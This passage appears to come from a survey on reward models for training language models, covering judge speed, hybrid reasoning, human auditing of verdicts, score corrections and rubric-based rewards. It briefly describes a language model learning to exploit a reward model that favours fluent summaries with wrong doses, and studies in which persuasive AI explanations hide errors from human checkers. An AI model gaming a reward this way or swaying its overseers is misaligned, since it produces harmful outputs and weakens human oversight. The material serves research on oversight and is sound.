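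The kind of reasoning also differs, since Wang and colleagues asked 2024 models for a short explanation, while Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length before answering. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 19 points on both the hard chat and reasoning categories, but by only 1 point on ordinary chat and 3.5 on safety. A written rubric helped more than reasoning on safety. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 percent on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so a model needs some basic ability before writing is useful.

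Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B kept its verdict after irrelevant changes, such as swapping the order of the answers or adding a claim that 90 percent of people preferred one of them. With reasoning, the verdict stayed the same after a swap in 91 percent of cases, up from 83 percent without it. When another model padded the worse answer with extra text, reasoning raised consistency from 74 to 83 percent. On hard chat pairs, however, labels such as "Human Expert" changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without.

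Neither study tested a model trained to reason at length while averaging its scores, so they don't show which method would be more accurate in that case. The answer probably also depends on how the direct judge was trained. On two of the four test sets in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, a model trained to output only verdicts matched or beat one trained to write.

### The cost of writing

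A fast verdict from F/S-RM takes one output token. With Qwen3-8B as the base, it takes 0.12 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for a slow one. If a training run needed 100,000 verdicts, producing them one at a time would take just over three hours in fast mode and about a month in slow mode. Developers process many answers in parallel, but the slow mode still requires more computation.

Jiao and colleagues measured several reward models on the same two graphics processors:

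| Model | Kind | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 0.25 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | Generative | 5.1 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative | 9.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative | 10.3 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Generative | 15.9 |

Even the 70-billion-parameter scalar model is about 20 times faster than the smallest generative one. Jiao and colleagues argue that this difference matters less when a training system scores answers in the background while it keeps updating the language model. Background scoring reduces the waiting, but the developer still has to pay for the processors.

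Jayarao and colleagues report a much smaller increase in computation from reasoning, a factor of only 1.82 for Qwen3-4B, but they count arithmetic operations instead of time. The two measures can differ widely because a model processes a long prompt in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. For a developer who needs quick verdicts, time is the more useful measure.

### Writing only when the model is uncertain

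Since writing helps on some pairs and not others, a model could avoid most of the extra computation by writing only when it needs to. F/S-RM's hybrid mode starts with a fast verdict and measures its confidence in two ways. The first is the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The second is the average negative log probability of the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B", which is high when the model gives almost no probability to anything else.

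Suppose the fast mode gives A about 0.60 and B about 0.40. The difference is 0.20, below the threshold of 0.64. If the other tokens have a probability of about one in a million each, the second measure is 13.8, which is also below its threshold of 15.1, so the model goes on to write. Wu and colleagues state that the model does this only when both measures are low. But using both measures saved fewer tokens than using either alone, which suggests that one low measure was enough in their experiments.

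The hybrid mode is about as accurate as always writing:

| Benchmark | Accuracy compared with always writing | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | +0.1 | 39% | 44% |
| RM-Bench | −0.3 | 22% | 35% |
| JudgeBench | +0.6 | 6% | 10% |

Most of the savings come from skipping critiques on easy pairs. On JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder, the model wrote critiques for about nine pairs in ten, so a developer whose prompts are mostly difficult would save very little.

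Wu and colleagues report that the hybrid mode caught 95.8 percent of the fast errors that writing could fix. That result is less impressive given that the model wrote for 61 percent of all pairs, since choosing the same number at random would have caught about 61 percent of those errors. Still, only 214 of the 5,687 verdicts it gave without writing were wrong, but an auditor has no critique to read for any of these verdicts.

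Writing can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the slow mode corrected the fast mode's errors in 26 percent of judgments but replaced its correct verdicts with wrong ones in 18 percent. If the model could always pick the right mode, its accuracy would be about 90 percent instead of 73. No real system can do that perfectly, but the gap suggests that developers could gain more by improving how the model chooses when to write than by having it write more.

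In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's uncertainty by asking it for five quick answers. If at least four agree, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning and a separate scoring model picks the best. The paper reports that this cuts delays by 62 percent, but its measurements, 2.2 seconds compared with 3.4, show a cut of about 35 percent. These timings come from maths problems, so they do not show how much time the method would save on a reward benchmark. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the method's accuracy is within 0.3 points of RM-R1 models of the same sizes, which always write out their reasoning. The study does not include the RM-R1 models in its comparison.

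### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

Developers want accurate reward models because they expect such models to train better language models. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* states this as a premise but does not test it. Jiao and colleagues argue that a less accurate scalar model could destabilize training, but their experiments measure only accuracy. Huang and colleagues note that earlier research found a disconnect between benchmark scores and actual effectiveness, so their own benchmark mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, which is closer to how developers use reward models.

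In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, the generative reward model RRM-32B scores 91.2 on RewardBench and 84.0 on RM-Bench, among the best results for models that reason in writing. Yet it made a language model worse in Lai and colleagues' training experiments, where accuracy alone was only weakly linked to training results.

One reason for the weak link is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while a language model in training keeps changing its answers to get more reward. Suppose two reward models each misjudge 5 percent of benchmark pairs. The first makes scattered mistakes that largely cancel out. The second always makes the same mistake, rewarding medicine summaries that read smoothly but give the wrong dose. A language model trained on the second model's scores could learn to write more and more summaries like Answer A.

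## Checking and correcting judgments by hand

When a reward model keeps making the same mistake, someone has to find it in the individual judgments and fix it. Attribute vectors make it easy to survey thousands of judgments and to change one predictably. Critiques make it easier to see what is wrong with a particular answer, but a persuasive critique can lead people to accept a wrong verdict.

### Searching through many judgments

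An auditor can average, sort and plot attribute vectors with ordinary software. Suppose the model from the leaflet example has judged 10,000 pairs of medicine summaries. The auditor calculates the contributions for every pair and finds that clarity adds 0.5 on average to the winner's lead, while correctness adds only 0.02. Correctness has the largest weight, so the model must usually be giving both answers similar correctness scores. Either the answers rarely differ in correctness, or the model's scores don't reflect the differences.

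To find out which, she has to read some pairs and check them against the leaflets. The vectors help her choose where to start, for example with pairs where correctness contributed nothing and clarity decided the result. But they don't show which sentence has the wrong dose. Averages can also hide faults. If a model scores half the answers one point too high for correctness and the other half one point too low, its average error is zero.

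A critique that mentions the wrong dose helps her find the error, but she can't average 10,000 critiques. Reading them at one minute each would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Instead, she could have a language model mark every critique that compares a dose with the leaflet, then use software to count them. If the model marked only 300 of the 10,000, she could reasonably suspect that the reward model often fails to check doses. However, the count depends on accurate marking, and it covers only what the critiques mention, which may not be what decided the verdicts.

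### Critiques that help people find errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether written critiques help people find errors. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on possible problems, quoting the passage each comment concerns. Most of the experiments used Python code that ChatGPT had written.

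To get errors with known locations, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

Contractors also wrote their own critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63 percent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the software libraries.

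However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

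A higher length modifier favours critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance between the two would be best for people who rate answers.

In another experiment, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and edited it. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and substantially more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added new ones, which suggests that people are better at filtering a critique than at noticing what it leaves out.

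The researchers also had CriticGPT review ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer again using the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference arises because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Still, this selection is useful to an auditor with limited time, who needs to know which answers to check.

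The people in these experiments assessed ChatGPT's answers, not a reward model's verdicts on them. The tasks are closely related, since reward models are trained on such assessments. But CriticGPT lists faults and the reader decides the rating, whereas a generative reward model's critique gives reasons for a particular verdict.

### Explanations that make errors harder to notice

Several studies have measured what happens when people see an AI system's conclusion together with its reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw an AI system's answers, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that six of the ten answers were correct. The participants were in four groups of 20, which differed in what else they saw:

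| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was correct | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations gave the best results in every column, but their readers still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers, and wrong verdicts are what an auditor is looking for. No group worked without the AI's answers, so the study can't show how many of those questions people would have got right by themselves. The recovery rates may also understate how well people would do with a reward model's verdicts, because on the LSAT they had to reject the AI's answer and then find the correct option, whereas rejecting a wrong choice between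 two answers leaves only the better one.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on abstract visual puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2 percent of its correct answers but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. In a separate experiment with the same kind of puzzle, people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Critiques of written answers may be more like the LSAT explanations, because readers can check them against a text.

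Reasons can also persuade people without adding any evidence. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o had written an argument for and an argument against each answer. The table shows how the average rating differed from earlier ratings that people gave without seeing any argument, with one figure for each of two question sets:

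| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

An argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point, and also showing the opposing argument only partly reversed the drop. Some of the drop may have occurred because high ratings have more room to fall. Oddly, arguments in favour of correct answers lowered their ratings too. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues that it is merely plausible. These were common-sense judgments, with no document to check. An auditor who looks at the leaflet should therefore find it easier to resist a false claim about a dose.

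A better model's explanations don't necessarily make its mistakes easier to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's reasoning. That difference is about four of 152 judgments, too few to show that the reasoning did harm, but the reasoning clearly didn't help much.

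Most of the study used language models as raters, and with these raters the most accurate models tended to write the least helpful justifications. Training on preferences made the justifications of one model, Tulu3.1-8B, less helpful. Before this training, they enabled raters to catch 71.7 percent of the wrong answers to grade-school maths problems that the raters had accepted on the answer alone. Afterwards, raters caught 60.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues think the training made the writing more fluent and so removed cues that something was wrong. Changing the style of the justifications did not help, but adding outside information, such as fact-check results, did.

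### Showing evidence without the verdict

The study closest to reward judging is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Participants checked the factual accuracy of sentences from Gemini's responses. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgment. Different groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of this output.

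The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. People judged 69.3 percent of these sentences correctly without help, and 73.3 percent with only the search results and quoted evidence. None of the other versions improved accuracy significantly.

When the assistant's judgment was correct, adding its reasoning and judgments raised people's accuracy from 71.3 percent to between 84 and 86 percent. When its judgment was wrong, adding them made people less accurate than they were without help. Evidence alone raised accuracy to 79.3 percent when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong.

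In a later round, when the raters had more practice and did better without help, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the assistant's judgment and confidence, made them less accurate.

These results suggest showing an auditor the passages that a critique quotes, such as the dose in Answer A beside the dose in the leaflet, and hiding the argument and verdict until she has decided. They also suggest sending her the judgments the model is least certain about. Jain and colleagues measured certainty by how often repeated runs of the assistant agreed. They accepted the assistant's judgment when it was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who were given evidence. This combination judged 91.3 percent of all sentences correctly, compared with 87.7 percent for the assistant alone.

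An auditor's attitude toward AI may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI system's annotations of emission tables. Those with less favourable views of AI corrected more of the errors. Extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference.

None of these experiments tested people checking attribute scores. The closest comparison is the group in Cohen and colleagues' experiments that saw a probability for each option, because they also had numbers without reasons. On the LSAT questions, they were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. On the visual puzzles, they had the highest recovery rate, 37.5 percent, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A probability is also less informative than a correctness score, because it does not show what is good or bad about an answer. The studies therefore do not show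 whether people would catch more errors with attribute scores or with critiques.

### Repairing the leaflet judgment

Once the auditor has found the wrong dose, an attribute vector gives her a direct way to correct the judgment. The model gave Answer A 3.5 for correctness. She changes this to 1.5 and leaves everything else alone:

R(A) = 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.40

R(B) = 3.05

A's margin moves from +0.15 to −0.65, so B wins. She could have calculated this change in advance by multiplying the weight by the correction, 0.4 × (−2) = −0.80. She can also calculate how precise the correction needs to be. Lowering A's correctness score by 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 would remove its lead, so B wins if the score is below 3.125. A colleague who thought A deserved 2.5 would reach the same verdict.

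The same kind of repair works in other models that compute their output from named scores. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image classifier that wrongly chose "barbershop" because it gave a high score to a barbershop sign that was not in the picture. Setting that score to zero corrected the classification.

This corrects only one judgment. The reward model will still give the wrong score to the next fluent summary with a wrong dose, so the auditor needs a change that also applies to later answers.

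**Changing a weight.** Lowering the clarity weight from 0.3 to 0.2 corrects the judgment. A's lead on clarity is then worth 0.40 instead of 0.60, and B wins by 0.05. Raising the correctness weight would not have helped here, because both answers originally had the same correctness score.

But the new weight applies to every prompt. If two essays are equally correct, and the first leads by 1.2 on clarity but trails by 1 on instruction-following, the first wins by 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06 under the old weight and loses by 0.06 under the new one. The change would also not reliably catch wrong doses, because Answer A would still win on clarity if it had kept to the word limit as well as B did.

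The auditor could add an attribute for agreement with the source, with a weight of 0.2. If A scored 1 and B scored 5, the attribute would contribute 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.80, and B would win by 0.65. This works only if the new scores reflect wrong doses, and a new regression head on the same language model may miss them.

Developers could collect corrected scores for many answers and **retrain the correctness head** on them. This addresses the fault itself, but it takes far more work, and one corrected score among thousands would hardly change the head. Retraining has the same limitation as a new head if developers leave the underlying language model unchanged.

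### Choosing which attribute labels to request

Retraining takes a lot of labeling because a model with ten attributes needs up to ten labels for every pair of answers. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the labeling by using the reward model to select which labels to request. They call their design a concept bottleneck reward model, where a "concept" is an attribute.

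The model scores answers on ten attributes, including correctness, honesty and readability. As in ArmoRM, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. But this model predicts a mean and a variance for each score, so it also estimates the score's uncertainty. Each label records which of two answers is better on one attribute. If the correctness scores for answers A and B have variances of 0.3 and 0.5, the difference between them has a variance of 0.8.

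In each round, the model requests 320 labels, and the researchers then retrain it. They compared four ways of choosing the labels:

- at random
- by variance, starting with the attribute differences about which the model is least certain
- by influence, which combines the variance with how much the reward margin would change if an attribute's score were set to a fixed high or low value
- by expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would teach the model

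The last method separates two kinds of uncertainty. It considers several plausible versions of the model and asks each for the probability that A is better on the attribute. With H standing for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for an even chance, the usual formula is:

Information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose every version gives A a 50 percent chance of being more readable. Both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The versions agree that the pair is a toss-up, and a label would not help choose between them. Now suppose that half of the versions give A a 90 percent chance of being more correct and the other half give it 10 percent. The average is again 50 percent, but each version has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. A label would show which versions are wrong. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in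 the opposite order, which would make the gain negative and is presumably a slip.)

Expected information gain improved the accuracy of the attribute predictions fastest. Influence came second, and variance made little difference. The accuracy of the model's overall preferences was about the same with every method, so the benefit was limited to the attribute scores.

The experiment did not involve people correcting scores. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. The ten attributes therefore fully determined the preferences, which might not be true of real human preferences. The researchers also trained the scores on attribute labels and preferences together, so the scores could drift toward whatever predicts preferences. ArmoRM avoids this risk by freezing its heads.

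### When correcting scores does not help

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested corrections on an artificial task where they knew the right answers. Their models classified pictures of robots into two types by first predicting body parts, such as the shape of the feet, and then computing the type from those predictions. Simulated experts corrected the parts about which a model was uncertain. A neural network that classified the pictures directly was right 88 percent of the time. The standard concept bottleneck model had the following accuracy:

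| List of body parts | Expert | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All uncertain parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete | Right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Some foot types missing | Always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Same list, labelled by another model | Always right | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

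When the attribute list was complete and the expert made no mistakes, correcting one score was enough to outperform the direct classifier. When the expert did make mistakes, correcting more than one score reduced the benefit. An auditor who is unsure about several scores may therefore do better to correct only the one most likely to change the verdict.

Corrections could not make up for missing attributes. About 40 percent of the test robots had a foot type that was not on the list in the third row. Even after the expert had corrected everything, the model was right about only 77 percent of these robots, compared with 92 percent of the rest. A reward model that scored only clarity and instruction-following would have the same problem with a response that gave a wrong dose.

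In the last row, accurate corrections made the model much worse because of concept leakage. The model's predictions contained more information than whether a part was present, and the final step had learned to rely on it. To check this, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own predictions to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no answer had changed.

The same could happen in a reward model whose developers fitted the weights to leaky scores. An auditor's 1.5 for correctness would measure correctness better, but it would remove whatever else the original score had contributed. Before relying on corrected scores, developers should therefore test whether they improve the verdicts on a sample of pairs.

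Changing a weight can also make later corrections less useful. The researchers restricted the weight of one body part the model could not detect reliably, and the weight became zero. The model's accuracy before corrections rose, but correcting every part then added only one or two points instead of about eight. If a developer gave correctness a weight of zero because the model scores it inaccurately, lowering Answer A's correctness score would no longer change the leaflet judgment.

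Language models may not be good substitutes for human correctors, even when equally accurate overall. A language model and the imperfect expert each identified about 80 percent of the parts correctly. The expert's corrections produced 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's produced only 11 percent, because the model's mistakes were concentrated on the part that most often needed correcting.

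These experiments used simulated experts and simple yes-or-no attributes, so the percentages won't carry over to reward models. The causes might still apply, since reward models can also have missing attributes and leaky scores.

### Editing a critique or its instructions

With a generative reward model, the auditor could write "Answer A gives the wrong dose" into the critique and have the model produce a new verdict. This works only if the verdict depends on the critique, which the causal tests described earlier are meant to measure.

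If the model reads both the critique and the answers, the edit may change the verdict, but Answer A's smooth prose could still outweigh it. The auditor has to run the model again to find out, because she cannot calculate the effect in advance as she could with the correctness score.

Editing is even harder when a model samples 32 critiques and adds up their scores, as DeepSeek-GRM can, because changing one critique has little effect on the total. If most of the critiques missed the wrong dose, she would probably have to edit many of them.

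Editing the instructions given to a model that writes critiques affects all its later judgments, much like changing an attribute's weight. For example, a developer might add, "Compare every dose with the source before considering style." This is easier than collecting new labels, but the model may not follow the instruction, and the change may also affect how it judges other prompts. The developer would need to rerun a set of earlier pairs with the new instructions to see which verdicts changed. Developers can also use corrected critiques as training examples, which is closer to retraining an attribute score.

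Editing text can be a dependable way to correct a model's judgments if the final step uses only that text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that works this way. One model describes the picture in several captions, and a second model chooses a category from the captions alone. For the 20 categories with the most errors in each of three datasets, the researchers added one phrase to every caption without changing the classifier. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, including a rise from 41.7 to 55.5 percent on pictures of birds.

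The classifier strongly associated the added phrase with the picture's true category, so the experimenters were in effect giving it a hint. The result shows that editing the text can change the output, but a person who didn't know the right category might not have been able to make the same improvement.

In a reward model built this way, the part that gives the verdict would receive only the critique, not the two answers. An auditor who edited the critique would then change all the evidence that part has, although she still could not calculate the effect in advance. The drawback is that the verdict could not take account of anything the critique left out. If the critique of the leaflet summaries never mentioned the dose, the part that gives the verdict could not detect the mistake.

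## Written criteria scored one at a time

Some reward models combine named scores with reasons that fit the case. They use a rubric, a list of written criteria for one prompt. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer satisfies each criterion, and a fixed rule turns its decisions into a reward. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics in training, the usual rule is a weighted sum:

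R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here s_i is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion i and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault, such as a false claim, gets a negative weight.

A rubric for the leaflet pair might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose given in the leaflet | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
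| Has no more than 100 words | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Reads smoothly | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Answer B wins by 5/6 to 1/6. The model with three general attributes gave both answers 3.5 for correctness and chose Answer A. A correctness score has to cover everything in the summary, and the auditor can't see which claims the model compared with the leaflet. The first criterion above covers one fact. The judge could still get it wrong, but the auditor could check by comparing just two numbers.

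All this depends on someone, or some model, having put the dose on the list.

### Turning people's comments into yes-or-no principles

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, take their criteria from comments that people have already written. The researchers work at the chip maker NVIDIA and call their data "binary flexible feedback". They started with 40,821 prompts from HelpSteer3, each with two answers and up to three human comments per answer, and processed the comments in five steps:

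1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the principles in each comment, meaning qualities that an answer either has or lacks. For every principle, it quotes the supporting passage from the comment and then marks the principle "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. Software discards any principle whose quotation does not resemble a passage in the comment. This removed 2.2 percent of them.
3. The researchers drop "helpfulness", which is an overall judgment, and everything marked "partially".
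4. They keep a principle only if each of the other annotators mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.
5. Three volunteers check a sample of 126. Their majority agreed with the extracted principle and its yes or no in 88.9 percent of cases.

For Answer A, the comment "Easy to read, but the dose is wrong" would produce "clarity: yes" and "accuracy of information: no". If the other two annotators had not noticed the dose, the fourth step would discard the accuracy principle. The researchers chose this strict filter to avoid training on mistaken criteria, but it also discards principles that record faults only one careful annotator found.

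They then trained a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is:

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. A user can name any principle when using the model, including one as specific as "states the dose given in the leaflet". But most training principles were much more general, and 55 percent were single words such as "clarity".

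The quotations support the training data but not the finished model's verdicts. The faster version outputs one token without an explanation. A second version writes out its reasoning before it answers and takes roughly a hundred times as long.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Named principle, one token | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
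| Same model, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Named principle, written reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The scalar model was trained on the same prompts and answers but was not given a principle. For the principle-based model, the researchers chose the principle that best described each part of a benchmark. When they used one principle throughout, its lead over the scalar model on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0, so much of the advantage comes from choosing a principle to suit each part.

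RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities. In each of its 487 pairs, all three human annotators agreed that one answer satisfies a principle and the other does not. The seven principles include clarity, relevance and the absence of repetition. The one-token model beat the scalar model by 2.1 points, or about ten pairs. It did better on repetition (100 against 89.7 percent) but slightly worse on accuracy (89.4 against 91.5 percent).

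The version that reasons in writing scored lower than every scalar model tested. Its developers suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code focus too much on correctness, even when the principle concerns something else. If so, a judge given one criterion may still apply others.

The researchers also used the reasoning version to train another language model, whose score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 percent. Training with the scalar model instead raised the score to 47.5 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the written reasoning.

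### One rubric per prompt, with tools for checking

Each of those rewards comes from a single principle. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces ReVeR, which writes a whole rubric for each prompt, from the prompt alone, and applies it to every answer. Many earlier systems derived criteria by comparing answers, which can miss a requirement that all the answers violate. If both leaflet summaries had the same wrong dose, a list of their differences would not include it.

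ReVeR has two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are explicit requirements, scored 0 or 1. Principles are matters of degree, scored from 0 to 100. The judge explains its verdict on each criterion, and it can write and run a short program to check things like word counts. The reward is:

R = (number of hard rules satisfied) + (sum of the principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Dividing by 101 instead of 100 keeps the second part below 1, so good style cannot make up for a broken rule. Suppose the dose and the word limit are hard rules, and clarity is the only principle. If Answer A scores 80 for clarity and Answer B scores 40, Answer A's reward is 0 + 80/101 = 0.79 and Answer B's is 2 + 40/101 = 2.40.

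Passing one hard rule can still make up for failing another. A summary with the wrong dose but the right length satisfies one rule, and so does a summary with the right dose that is too long. The clearer one would then rank higher.

In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user wanted a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR and an earlier system, Rubric-ARM, wrote nearly the same rule. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose the answer with 16 in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge could only read the answers and chose the one with 13 every time.

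ReVeR's training data comes from pairs of answers in existing preference datasets. A stronger model wrote rubrics and scored each answer without seeing which one the dataset labelled as better, and the researchers kept the 73 percent of pairs in which its scores agreed with the label. This avoids the after-the-fact justifications in RM-R1's training data.

Liu and Wang's 4-billion-parameter model averages 68.1 percent over eleven sets of test pairs, compared with 57.0 percent for its untrained base model and 66.3 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-ARM. Its advantage is largest on prompts with explicit instructions. It scores 81.0 percent on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, well below the 95.3 percent of 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 models.

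### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

A judge can score each criterion in a separate request or score the whole rubric in one. The reward is an exact sum in both cases. The usual argument for separate requests is that they reduce halo.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two methods. Three language models judged 1,021 items, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, against human labels. Each model judged the same 5,003 combinations of item and criterion by both methods:

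| Judge | Cost, separate | Cost, whole rubric | Change in accuracy with whole rubric | Same, without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 points | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 points | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 points | +1.2 |

Judging each criterion separately took almost five times as many requests as judging the whole rubric at once, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge has to write about every criterion with both methods. Neither method was clearly more accurate. When given the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini did about six points better on the learner essays, but Luna did about five points worse on long answers to questions and Gemini did four or five points worse on HelpSteer2.

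Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages suggest. Depending on the judge, 12 to 24 percent of verdicts changed between the two methods. Repeating an identical whole-rubric request on a sample of the items also changed 7 to 14 percent. An auditor who disputes a verdict should run it again before looking for a deeper cause. The study did not measure halo between criteria, so separate requests may still be worth the extra cost for someone who needs independent verdicts.

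The study also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes nothing. When the language models judged criteria separately, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another 4. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. On the ordinal criteria that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, about twice the rate expected by chance. Human raters disagreed on some of these criteria, so not every repeated answer is a clear mistake. Still, agreement between two models is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

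Scores for separate criteria do make it easier to see where a judge fails. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the software used in that study, reports that one judge had a recall of 0.70 for brevity and only 0.14 for verbosity, a difference that a single overall accuracy figure would not show.

### What the combination keeps and what it gives up

Scoring written criteria one at a time gives the auditor an exact sum, as an attribute vector does, so she can calculate in advance how correcting a verdict would change the total. It also gives her reasons as specific as those in a critique, about the particular leaflet and dose. The sum still doesn't explain why the judge thought an answer satisfied a criterion, although there is less to explain when the question is narrow.

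An auditor who uses criteria written for each prompt loses a common scale. An answer to a prompt with one hard rule can earn at most 1.99 from ReVeR, while an answer to a prompt with five can earn 5.99, so a reward of 2.4 may be excellent or poor depending on the prompt. This matters little for training methods that compare only answers to the same prompt, but it is a problem for an auditor surveying 10,000 judgments. "States the dose given in the leaflet" appears in one rubric, "names both creators of Superman" might appear in another, and their average would mean nothing. She could have a model sort the criteria into types and count failures by type, but the result would depend on the sorting. With one named principle for every prompt, she could ask the same question about every answer, but she would lose the specific reasons.

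Yes-or-no criteria also stop being useful when both answers are good, because two answers that satisfy every criterion get the same reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, points out that such criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones much better than good answers from excellent ones.

### Missing and badly worded criteria

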